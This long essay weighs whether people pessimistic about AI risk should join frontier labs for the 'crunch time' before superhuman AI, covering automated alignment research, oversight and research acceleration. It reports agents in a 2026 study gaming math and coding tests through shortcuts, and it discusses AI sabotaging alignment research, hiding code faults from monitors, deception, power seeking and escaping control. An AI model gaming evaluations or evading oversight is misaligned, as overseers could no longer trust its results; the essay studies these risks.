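# Being at a frontier AI lab in the critical period before superhuman AI

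## The argument and its premises

People who study the dangers of advanced AI have disagreed for years about whether to work for the companies that build it. The choice is hardest for someone who expects the safety effort to fail. For example, a leading AI company might offer a job on its safety team to a researcher who has spent several years on methods for keeping AI systems under human control, and who has concluded that they will probably not be ready in time. She could instead do similar research at a non-profit, or join a campaign to halt the technology. If she accepts, her salary, and probably some of her savings, will come from a company whose product she thinks may end in catastrophe. One argument for accepting, even if she remains pessimistic, is that the work that settles the outcome will come late, in the months or years just before AI overtakes human experts, and that only people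 who already work at the leading company will be able to take part.

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where much of his work was writing about the risk that AI systems might seek power. In the autumn of 2025 he left for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he described himself as substantially more worried about catastrophe from misaligned AI than the typical member of Anthropic's staff or leadership. He was not sure that the move was right. He took a job helping to design the document that sets out how Claude should behave, partly because he thought the work suited him and partly to see up close a process he had long described from a distance. He also thought that such a job could be right even at a company that did more harm than good, provided that his own work there did good.

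Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025, gave a reason closer to the argument. *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) says that working at a company that trains large models would let him influence their design before deployment. He had also considered founding a security non-profit and, briefly, taking a university job, and he liked that he could leave Anthropic after two months without causing anyone else much trouble. He committed to one year. If fully general AI then looked possible within a few years, he would probably rethink the decision from the start, whereas under the argument discussed here that prospect is the main reason to work at a lab.

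### The basic terms

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability reached at the time. The companies that qualify change over time. In an August 2024 revision of its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, with Mistral and xAI as contenders.

Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Ajeya Cotra used to lead technical safety grant-making at Open Philanthropy and now works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that present systems, the systems they help to build, and the successors of those must all be honest, steerable and motivated to help people. A pessimist here is anyone who thinks, for whatever reason, that alignment will probably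 not be solved in time.

Cotra uses "superhuman AI" in a strict sense, taken from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, to mean a system that outperforms the best human expert in the relevant field at every task a person can do remotely from a computer. She expected such systems to arrive probably in the early 2030s, but she may now consider that forecast too slow. The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast the interview in spring 2026 as the podcast episode *It's Crunch Time*. The episode opened with the news that Cotra had since published an article admitting that she had underestimated AI again, because predictions she made in January were starting to come true within a couple of months.

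The critical period is the months or years just before superhuman AI, when models are capable enough to be dangerous and to do research. Many writers call it "crunch time". Podcast host Nathan Labenz described it as a potentially short window in which AI can greatly accelerate AI research but has not yet escaped human control. He thought it had arguably begun.

Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model for its own work, often before the public can use it and sometimes without any public release. An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that proposes, runs and assesses alignment research with little human help.

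### How AI could speed up AI research

The argument for a short critical period rests on a feedback loop. A lab improves its models by repeating a cycle in which researchers propose a change to the design or the training method, write the code, run an experiment, read the results and decide what to try next. If AI systems can carry out the whole cycle, the lab can run many copies of them at once, at any hour. The improvements they find go into the next model, which is then better at research than the last, and the cycle shortens again.

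If an engineer has to approve every change, the loop can run no faster than the engineer can read. Cotra therefore thinks that very fast progress would require AI systems to take over most management, approval and review as well as the experiments. She would like labs to report the fraction of internal code changes that AI systems both wrote and reviewed, because a rising fraction would show both the growth in the systems' ability and how much authority staff had handed over to them.

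Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave rough estimates of the loop's speed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview. In the fastest of the three scenarios he plans for, labs automate AI research within one to four years, and then perhaps five years of progress take place in a year, six months or even three months. In his middle scenario, automation arrives later, perhaps in the early 2030s, and better algorithms may not be enough to sustain the loop. Growth then depends on building many more chips, and the same transition takes three to ten years. In the third, which he thinks increasingly unlikely, progress with present methods stalls until someone finds a new approach or the economy can pay for much more computing power.

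None of the early steps in the fast scenario requires a public release. A lab with a good enough research agent could use it internally to build a better one, and new dangers could appear while the public was still using an older model. Todd thinks a company could perhaps keep the start of this process secret for at least a couple of months, which is a long time if the whole process lasts six months.

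The loop also creates an opportunity, because AI systems that do capabilities research could also do alignment research. Cotra hopes labs will then redirect a large share of their AI labour to protective work, with each generation of systems helping people to align and control the next. She finds versions of this idea in the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In her account, the default course might leave about twelve months between the start of the acceleration and a superintelligence that nobody could control. She considers that too little time and would prefer a pause. Anyone who wants to take part in the redirected work would have to be in a position to do so when it starts.

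### The seven premises

The case for taking the job in order to be present in the critical period can be set out as seven claims.

1. The decisive alignment work comes late. Most of what determines whether superhuman AI is aligned takes place in the critical period, when the dangerous systems or their near relatives exist and researchers can study them.
2. AI systems do much of this work, and people still matter to it. Automated alignment researchers supply most of the labour, while people choose problems, check results and decide how far to trust what the systems produce.
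3. The work takes place inside the lab with the most capable systems. Outsiders lack the models, the computing power or the information, or get them too late.
4. A person can be at that lab in time. She can tell which lab will lead, get a job there, and still hold a useful post when the critical period begins.
5. Her aims survive the wait. She avoids capture, meaning a change in her beliefs, her aims or her willingness to object that comes from the lab's money, company or rules and not from good reasons.
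6. A few people can change what the lab does. Inside staff, the employees whose main aim is to lower the risk of catastrophe from their employer's systems, can get measures adopted that the lab would otherwise have skipped.
7. The benefit exceeds the harm done meanwhile. That harm includes the acceleration cost, which is the damage done if her work brings dangerous systems sooner.

The argument needs both halves of the second claim to be true, so automated researchers must do a great deal while human judgement is still scarce. If they needed no human help, one more employee would add nothing. If they were of little use, a few months would be too short for the research, and the case for waiting until the critical period would be much weaker.

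The last claim depends on what else the person could do. 80,000 Hours lists government institutes, non-profit research groups and universities among the alternatives, and it believes most jobs at frontier labs speed up the technology. A safety job at a lab therefore has to do more good than the best outside job, by a margin larger than the harm it causes, which is a higher standard than being useful.

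Because the first six claims must hold together for the promised benefit to arrive, their probabilities multiply. Write p₁ for the probability of the first claim, p₂ for the probability of the second given the first, and so on, each one conditional on those before it. The probability that all six hold is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

and the seventh claim comes to P × B > C, where B is the expected benefit of being inside if the other claims hold, measured against the best alternative job, and C is the expected harm. Someone who gives each of the six a probability of 90 per cent should give their conjunction about 53 per cent. At 80 per cent each it falls to 26. If five stand at 90 per cent and one at 20, the result is about 12, and even complete certainty about the other five would only raise it to 20. One weak premise sets a ceiling on the whole, however good the evidence for the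 rest. These numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured the probabilities.

The arithmetic simplifies in other ways too. Most of the claims can be partly true. For example, half of the important work might take place inside the leading lab and half elsewhere. A low value of P is also not decisive by itself, because if B is a reduction in the risk of human extinction, a one-in-ten chance of achieving it may be worth a good deal. But the harm can begin in the first week of the job and accrues whether or not the critical period turns out as expected, while the benefit comes later, and only if all six conditions hold.

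There can be other reasons to take a safety job at a lab that don't depend on these premises. Carlini wanted to do security research on current models, and Carlsmith expected to learn a great deal even if he did not stay. Such reasons could justify the job for someone who rejected half of the premises, but they would not establish the narrower claim that a pessimist ought to be at a lab for the sake of the critical period.

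### Where the idea comes from

The argument developed in parts on online forums where AI safety researchers discuss their work, and no single text contains all of it. Two expressions used there did much to shape it. "Endgame safety" refers to the work that people could not do, or did not do, before powerful systems were near. Some who used the expression meant it as a warning, because they feared that colleagues would treat the endgame as a reason to delay research or even to speed up the technology. "Crunch time" came to refer to the related idea that hours of safety work will be scarcest and most valuable just before a dangerous model goes into use.

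The premise about working inside a frontier lab came from career advice. The 80,000 Hours guide, first published in June 2023, said that staff at these labs may have stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators than outsiders. It gave as much attention to the dangers, including speeding up AI development, having one's beliefs changed, and being paid so much that it is difficult to leave, and it concluded that "it's complicated".

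The best-known version of the claim about small numbers dates from January 2025, when Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety organisation outside the labs, published *Ten people on the inside*. In this short scenario, Shlegeris (2025) asked what roughly ten worried employees could do at a company that cared little about misalignment. By 2026 podcast hosts could refer to "people on the inside" as a familiar position. Labenz suggested to Todd, roughly, that without an international treaty, which he thought some way off, companies will build these systems anyway, so a small number of employees who care about the right things may hold some of the most influential positions there are.

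Optimists can easily reach this conclusion. Cotra calls herself fundamentally fairly optimistic about using early systems to manage the risks of later ones, and anyone who shares that view will want competent people at the labs to do this work. She also reports that many of those who worry most about AI dismiss the plan as crazy because it relies on the source of the problem to solve it. Todd thinks much of the disagreement over lab jobs comes down to "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. People who put it very high and see no hope in alignment research tend to favour an indefinite halt and to regard lab work as useless or harmful.

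Yet parts of the argument are meant for people with a high estimate of the risk. If researchers will do the decisive work later, with far better tools, the poor state of alignment now is weaker evidence about how things will turn out. Precautions also have diminishing returns, so at a lab that has taken almost none, the first few may take little effort and remove a good deal of risk, even if the remaining risk is very large. Todd gave this as part of the reasoning behind the ten-person scenario, and added that it would also be "pretty scary" if no one who worried about safety worked at any of the top labs.

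## Why the decisive work might come late

The case for late work starts from a doubt about today's alignment experiments. Researchers want to know how to keep control of a model that could cause a catastrophe if its developer deployed it carelessly. Until such a model exists, they have to experiment on weaker ones and hope the results carry over. Some supporters of the crunch-time view call such a model "ASL-4", after the fourth of the AI Safety Levels in Anthropic's safety policy, though they use the label loosely.

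A weak model is a poor substitute for a highly capable one in safety research, partly because the best argument for its safety is that it couldn't do much harm if it tried. That argument fails once a model becomes capable, and the research behind it doesn't help developers make a new one. Other experiments imitate the danger. For example, a researcher might train a small model to hide faults in computer code and measure how often a second model finds them. A detection rate of 95 per cent would apply only to those two models and that kind of fault. A far more capable system might hide faults of a kind that nobody had thought to test.

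### Months of preparation for days of work

Supporters of the view expect about 90 per cent of the real work to fall between the end of training for the first dangerous model and its deployment inside the lab. During that interval the safety staff have the actual model and the plan for using it, including the monitoring software. They can ask a red team, colleagues who play the attacker, to test whether the model could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards. The result is evidence about the very risk the lab is considering. The interval ends at internal deployment because a model that writes code and runs experiments inside the lab can already do damage there.

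The interval would probably be short, because a lab that holds back its best model loses ground to competitors and, by one guess, a billion dollars of revenue a day. If only one lab's safety staff can use the model, the work might also fall to far fewer people than the safety researchers now at labs, universities and non-profits. An hour of a safety researcher's time would then be worth much more than it is today.

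People who expect the decisive work to come late would spend months now to save days later. Suppose the lab allows thirty days between training and internal deployment, and the safety team needs ten of them to write its testing software, leaving twenty for the tests. If someone had spent six months writing the software beforehand, the team would have all thirty days, or 50% more testing time. Spending six months to gain ten days can make sense if a day in the later period is worth much more than a day now.

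Supporters therefore run experiments on today's models while distrusting the numbers, a practice that some of them call "weak-proxy research". They start with a problem they expect to meet in the critical period, think it through until they find something they are unsure of, and build a small experiment that includes it. They keep the tools and a rough lesson from the results, such as which of two techniques to try first. Inspect, a framework for testing models, and TransformerLens, a library for examining their internals, could be useful again when the dangerous model arrives. The field also learns which researchers are good at which tasks, so that a lab doesn't have to find out during an emergency.

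Nobody has measured the 90 per cent, and it is hard to see how anyone could beforehand. Even some people who like this reasoning think an hour of very good research now is worth as much as an hour in the critical period. If they are right, a researcher with a strong idea has no reason to wait.

A more damaging objection is that weak experiments can do harm because people give the results too much weight, whereas an ideal reasoner would discount them properly and still learn a little. A team that has read a dozen encouraging papers about a monitoring technique may enter the critical period confident in it and overlook a fatal fault that a team with no expectations would have looked for. Defenders of weak-proxy research concede the problem. They say experienced researchers treat the results as rough, while newcomers take the figures at face value and mistake the experts' warnings for ordinary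 modesty. Critics reply that the experts over-interpret too, because even a rough lesson may not carry over, and a technique that outperforms others on a small model could do worse than them on a large one. The critics seem to be right about the lessons, but their point applies less to the tools and the training of people, which would keep much of their value even if every published result proved misleading.

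### Whether early work adds or multiplies

The value of preparation also depends on how human and AI effort combine. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an alignment researcher, contrasted two simple possibilities in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025). He suspected that people who expect most safety work to happen at crunch time are just short of ideas, but he granted that their reasoning has some logic.

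In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and all that matters is whether people and AI systems together do enough. Suppose people produce 10 units before the critical period and AI systems produce 90 during it. Doubling the human work would raise the total from 100 to 110, and removing it would lower the total to 90.

In the multiplicative model, people direct AI researchers and judge their work, much as a professor supervises graduate students. Output is limited by how well the supervisors can tell good research from bad, so the model multiplies human understanding by AI effort. If both are 10, the output is 100. Doubling the understanding raises it to 200, and with no understanding the output is zero, however many AI systems the lab runs. Gietelink Oldenziel suggested that each unit of research experience gained today would be worth ten times as much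 in output during the critical period.

The truth could easily lie between the two. Economists often combine inputs with a formula of the type

Q = Hᵃ × Aᵇ

where Q is research output, H is human understanding, A is AI effort, and the exponents a and b set how much each one matters. If a is 1, doubling human understanding doubles the output. If a is 0.3, doubling it raises the output by about 23 per cent, because 2 to the power 0.3 is 1.23. Nobody knows the right value for alignment research.

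The choice of model changes what a worried researcher should do this year. If her work only adds to a much larger total, she might do better to campaign for a pause, or to study how to get safe work out of AI systems. (Gietelink Oldenziel pointed out that many campaigners for a pause seem to share the crunch-time assumption, since unless they expect a very long pause, they must think research will go faster later.) If her understanding multiplies what AI systems produce, she should be building it now, preferably by working on ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI models won't make obsolete.

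One respondent to Gietelink Oldenziel agreed that supervision will be the bottleneck but doubted that knowledge of the subject would relieve it for long. The respondent thought it more useful to prepare through "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems whose work people can't check unaided, such as reading a model's written reasoning, monitoring its internal activity, demanding formal proofs and having models debate each other. With better oversight, a lab could use a more powerful model without raising the chance of catastrophe, which would help with every research problem. A sceptic objected that nobody can calculate that chance, since experts' estimates of doom range from 0.0001 to 99 per cent. The defender answered that a safety team only needs to judge whether it is equally worried by two plans for deploying a model it has already tested. This doesn't resolve the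 sceptic's doubt about the numbers, but labs have to make such comparisons anyway.

The same exchange produced a practical division between work to do before the critical period and work that can wait. The early work includes whatever is necessary to use AI researchers safely, and problems that AI will do little to speed up, such as conceptual questions and policy. It also includes problems that a few years of effort could turn into a form that AI systems can handle. Projects that consist mostly of writing code and running experiments can wait, because a job that takes most of a year by hand may soon take weeks.

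One participant suggested that for some users the multiplier is negative. They could get value from language models only on questions whose answers they almost knew already, because otherwise they couldn't spot the convincing wrong answers that usually came first. The objection about false confidence applies on a larger scale in a lab, where a supervisor with a mistaken theory of alignment could use AI researchers to produce a large body of work that supports it.

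### The extra years

The argument works only if a great deal of research can be done in the late period, which may last only a year or two. Ryan Greenblatt supposed, "quite optimistically", that safety researchers might have one year with AI systems that make their work three times as fast and another with systems that make it ten times as fast. They might lose half the benefit because the systems take time to fit into real projects, precautions make them less useful, and safety work is hard to speed up. He estimated that this would give them the equivalent of six additional years of research.

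The sum is roughly right. A year at three times the normal speed gives three years of work and a year at ten times gives ten, for a total of thirteen. Two of those years would have passed anyway, so the gain is eleven, and half of that is 5.5. Halving all thirteen gives 6.5, but that includes the two ordinary years, so the gain would be 4.5.

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt defines a speed-up of Y times as one that is as useful to an AI company, for making more powerful AI, as having its employees run Y times faster. The definition allows the company to spend as much on computing for AI assistance as it spends on salaries. He warns that a fivefold speed-up of labour doesn't necessarily make research five times faster, because research needs more than labour. Suppose people work for 60 per cent of a project's time and wait for training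 runs for the other 40. If the work goes ten times faster and the waiting doesn't change, the project takes 46 per cent as long, which makes it about 2.2 times faster. If the work goes three times faster, the project is about 1.7 times faster. One year at each of these speeds would together contain only about 3.8 years of research, before any loss to precautions or delays.

Alignment research may also speed up less than other research. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering, AI companies can more easily train their systems on tasks that are easy to check, and the systems can keep working at such tasks and correcting their mistakes. Much of the code for an alignment experiment is easy to check, but a new theory of what makes a system trustworthy is not. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues,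 2026) points out that existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and proposes measures that labs could track to find out.

If capabilities research does speed up more than alignment research, the extra years of alignment work are worth less than they look. While alignment researchers gained six years of work, colleagues at the same lab would gain perhaps ten years of progress towards more dangerous systems, so the problem would grow as the alignment researchers worked on it. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith separates whether AI systems can safely do alignment research from whether they can do enough of it. Greenblatt's estimate bears on the second question, and how much is enough depends on how fast capabilities advance.

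### Work that cannot be hurried

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised several of these difficulties earlier, in *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. Byrnes agreed that some safety work has to wait for the endgame. For instance, nobody can check every line of a system's source code for bugs before the code exists. But he objected to two conclusions people draw from this.

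One view is that researchers should bring the endgame forward so that they can start working on it. Byrnes answered that bringing it forward by a given number of years has the same effect as putting every alignment researcher to sleep for those years. He thought it would be better for them to do what they can in the meantime and continue afterwards. A commenter doubted that anyone seriously held the view Byrnes was attacking, and he added a more careful version of it, in which an earlier endgame would be less rushed because less spare computing power would have built up by then. He thought this version was fragile because it depends on guessing which obstacles researchers will meet and in what order.

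Another commenter offered a different reason to prefer an early start. If three companies have the most powerful models and one of them cares mainly about safety, perhaps a third of automated research will go to safety. Two years later, when two more large companies and three start-ups have caught up, the share might be an eighth. This reasoning assumes that every company runs the same amount of research, and that a company which cares about safety will spend its AI labour accordingly. Anyone who speeds up a favoured lab for this reason also accepts the drawbacks of acceleration, for a benefit that depends on both assumptions.

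The other conclusion Byrnes rejected, which is closer to the crunch-time view, is that the field should shift resources from present to future research because later researchers will know more about how powerful AI works and will have early versions to test. Byrnes agreed that later researchers would be better placed in some ways but thought they would be much worse placed in others. They would be in a rush, because if they didn't deploy soon, someone less careful probably would. They couldn't make up for lost time by hiring ten times as many people, since some research has to proceed in sequence and the best candidates would already have jobs. He thought clearing up confused concepts was especially likely to take years. Persuading the rest of the field could take even longer, as it did with evolution and plate tectonics, where acceptance partly had to wait for a new generation of scientists.

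He also questioned how much the early versions would help. A researcher might have a system that reliably deceives its users and still not know how to fix it. She might apply a remedy that only makes the deception harder to detect. Or she might discover that the whole approach was wrong when the lab had no time left to start again.

AI systems that do research weaken one part of this case. Byrnes was thinking mainly of extra people, who add labor but don't think any faster. Greenblatt's multiples describe staff who in effect work faster, which does shorten the time needed to develop a series of ideas that each depend on the last. But even very fast researchers have to wait for long training runs to finish and for regulators, executives and rival labs to be persuaded. How much of the problem remains depends on what alignment turns out to require. Some researchers think that AI systems can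 greatly speed up ordinary machine-learning experiments, and that running many of these on powerful models would solve much of alignment. Others think that the essential part is a theory nobody has yet, and that many experiments might only encourage a lab to continue without one. People in the second group have little reason to count on the late period, whatever speed-up they expect.

Byrnes and the supporters of weak-proxy research still both advise against waiting for the dangerous model to arrive before starting work. Byrnes thinks that some work belongs to the endgame and some can start now, and that people should plan for both. The supporters of weak-proxy research want months of preparation.

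### If the period has no clear beginning

A lab may never go through the sequence assumed so far, in which it trains a dangerous model, studies it and then decides whether to use it. It could instead keep replacing parts of a system made of several models and tools until the whole became dangerous without anyone noticing at the time. AI systems have entered research at the leading companies piece by piece, and *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), found that they are already increasingly integral to it.

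It can be hard to tell whether even a single model has crossed the threshold. In 2025 Greenblatt wrote in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that he doubted Anthropic could rule out that Claude Sonnet 4 and other models weaker than Claude Opus 4 had crossed a lower threshold in its policy, on help with weapons of mass destruction, because the available evidence and understanding were too weak. Observers also disagree about whether the critical period has started. Labenz thought it arguably had. Ruthenis wrote in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that "I don't think we're in the crunch time", because current methods still need far more data than people do and learn shallow skills from it.

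Much depends on the speed of "takeoff", the passage from AI that helps with research to AI far beyond human ability. Larsen complains in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that "fast" and "slow" takeoff are unclear concepts with several definitions. Under one definition, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This definition measures economic growth, so takeoff could count as slow while one lab's research was moving much faster.

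Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a debate between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes what would follow from two extremes, a sudden takeoff and a slow one. If takeoff is sudden, there is little warning, and people must have the whole theory of alignment ready beforehand because they can't learn by trial and error. The late period is then too short to work in, so the first premise of the argument fails. If takeoff is slow, people don't have to get everything right in advance, but the outcome depends on competition among many companies and governments, with "no real locus of control". There is then plenty of late work, but no one has to be in a particular place to do it.

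The argument for a lab job therefore needs something in between, with a final stretch long enough for research and concentrated enough to happen largely in one lab. This is possible. Even the gradual takeoff described in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* ends quickly, because AI systems do most of the research by then. That ending might still be slower than Greenblatt expects. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a podcast debate, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, said he had long doubted that vast numbers of superintelligent systems would follow within about a year of human-level AI. He suspected that shortages of computing power and of data from human experts would slow progress.

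### Being present late

If most of the work does come late, that is a reason to be at the lab late, but not necessarily to join now. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the first dangerous model goes into internal use three years from today, that the critical period is the last six months before then, and that a researcher at the lab contributes the same share of the work throughout. If 90 per cent of the work falls in those six months, so does 90 per cent of her contribution. Any harm her job does by accelerating AI development builds up over all thirty-six months. If it builds up evenly, joining after thirty months instead of today would keep nine-tenths of the benefit and cause a sixth of the harm.

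Under the multiplicative model, the earlier months are more valuable because people can use them to gain understanding, and they can do that wherever they learn most. That will be a lab for some people, but for others it may be a university or a non-profit, where they can spend two years on a difficult idea with no product to support. Inspect and TransformerLens are available in all these places.

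The calculation assumes that the lab would hire her in the thirtieth month, that she would be useful almost at once, and that she would know when that month had come. In a gradual takeoff she might not recognise it, because there may be no event to signal it. Someone who doubts these assumptions has a reason to join earlier, but that reason concerns hiring, training and foresight, and would apply even if much less than 90 per cent of the work came late.

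## What automated researchers can do and what people would still do

If the late period has to fit years of research into months, AI systems will do most of the work. This plan was proposed before any system could carry it out. In *alignment mvp*, a 2022 post, Jan Leike observed that people can solve only a tiny fraction of all problems, and that a complete and permanent solution to alignment may not be among them. He proposed a smaller goal, a "minimal viable product" for alignment, meaning an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. By the summer of 2023, he and Ilya Sutskever were leading a team at OpenAI that meant to build one. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the AXRP podcast, described the plan as building a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability, which would then solve the rest of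 the problem, all within four years.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith defends a demanding version of automation, in which an AI system would safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building this system can't be harder than having people design an aligned superintelligence on their own, since anyone who could do that could also build the lesser system. He thinks it is probably much easier, and once the system exists, it can do the remaining research faster than people could. The plan would still fail if no amount of work at the level of human experts were enough, or if a lab built the system but gave it too little time or computing power.

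Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control would also be able to do alignment research at this level. If so, AIs will have this ability before one escapes, and the difficulty is getting good work out of them safely. A system with aims of its own might sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. Even a system without such aims might produce work that merely pleases its assessors, if they can't tell good alignment research from bad.

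He thinks people might still supervise automated researchers much better than themselves, for example by reading the work as it comes out and stepping in only when they see a problem. He uses "hand-off" for the stage at which people no longer contribute anything meaningful to the safety or quality of the research. A person who goes to a lab for the critical period is counting on the time between the arrival of useful automated researchers and hand-off.

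### Research that people can check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a number that should go up or down, such as a model's error when it predicts text. Much capabilities research is like this, as is some alignment research, such as efforts to lower the rate at which a model flatters its users. Ordinary science is harder to evaluate, because people must decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. But further experiments can correct their mistakes, and he thinks the record of fields like physics and biology justifies some confidence. He puts most experimental work on alignment in this group and calls it empirical. One of his examples is the discovery that models trained to write insecure code become misaligned in other ways too. Such work has an advantage over biology, since researchers can look inside a model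 and repeat an experiment at computer speed.

Conceptual research has no such check when people have to judge it. Carlsmith's examples from outside AI include philosophy and speculation about the future, where people think, argue and often go on disagreeing. In alignment, conceptual research includes identifying new threats, defining what an agent is, and constructing the overall argument that a system is safe. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

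Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical research first and using it to find out how to check the rest. Suppose an AI system is good at string theory, and a lab has kept some recent results out of its training data. Physicists from other fields could try to reproduce those results with the system's help, perhaps by having two copies argue opposite sides. If they succeeded, the lab would have a method for getting reliable work in a subject that its staff couldn't judge unaided. But he admits that philosophy and forecasting have fewer agreed answers to test against, so the lab would partly be hoping that a method that worked for string theory also worked for an argument about the safety of its next model.

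He is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first good automated researcher without a major conceptual advance. Somebody would still have to combine many experimental results to judge whether the system was safe enough to use, and he considers that partly conceptual work.

### Two experiments at Anthropic

Where a number is available, automation has already gone some way. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, set nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

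PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak model's score, C is the score the strong model would reach with correct labels, and S is the score the strong model reaches with the weak model's labels. If W is 60, C is 80 and S is 70, the PGR is 0.5.

Two researchers on the team spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 combined hours of work at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they had many more working hours and were free to invent new methods, while the two people were adjusting old ones. The team then tested two of the agents' methods on new data. The best method worked on both mathematics and computer code, but the other failed on code. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production infrastructure, the gain was half a point, which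 could have been noise. The team suspected that its own set-up was partly responsible.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics test, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the right one. On the coding test, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were more often correct. The researchers therefore kept these two tests out of the main competition.

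Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described proposing research directions as the only meaningful human contribution to the study. That omits the people who chose the problem, built the tests and recognised the shortcuts as shortcuts. Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck was moving towards designing evaluations that agents can work on without exploiting them.

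A larger study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small open models. For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of these five proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result, and submitted the code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about thirty minutes on a single H200, a powerful AI chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents shared their findings and started again. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and the scoring program disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

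Three to five public tests measured each fault. The score on each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that the method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on the third would therefore score zero overall, although its ordinary average would be 53 per cent.

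| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false when pressed | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
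| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

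The improvements appeared on the tests the agents were trying to pass, on a further test the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In most cases, the improvements also held up in automated conversations designed to provoke the fault.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the study's team then implemented and tested. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed only 10 per cent of the gap. On three of the faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the checks on general ability.

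Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers never saw how their ideas had performed and couldn't revise them. The agents revised theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high on average. The team also notes that stronger researchers at frontier labs, with more time and resources, might have produced better ideas.

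The study supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150.

In the August study, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, in 30 runs of each. Wen and colleagues had found the opposite in April, when agents with assigned directions made faster progress and finished with better results. The August result seems to leave people with even less to do, but the agents all began by reading human research and drew on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. The experiment therefore tested whether one more human suggestion helped agents that already had the literature, on a problem for which people had already built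 the tests.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours it had closed 65 per cent of the gap in a set of automated audits, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is close to what Leike had in mind, with one model helping to align a better one. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audits covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Another version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). If nobody has yet described a fault, there is no test for it, and these agents would have no score to improve.

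### When nobody supplies the score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different trial with the same model, Opus 4.8. The trial used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data reaching a certain type of model. An agent had six days on each question, $3,000 to spend on its own use of the model, and further credit for computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

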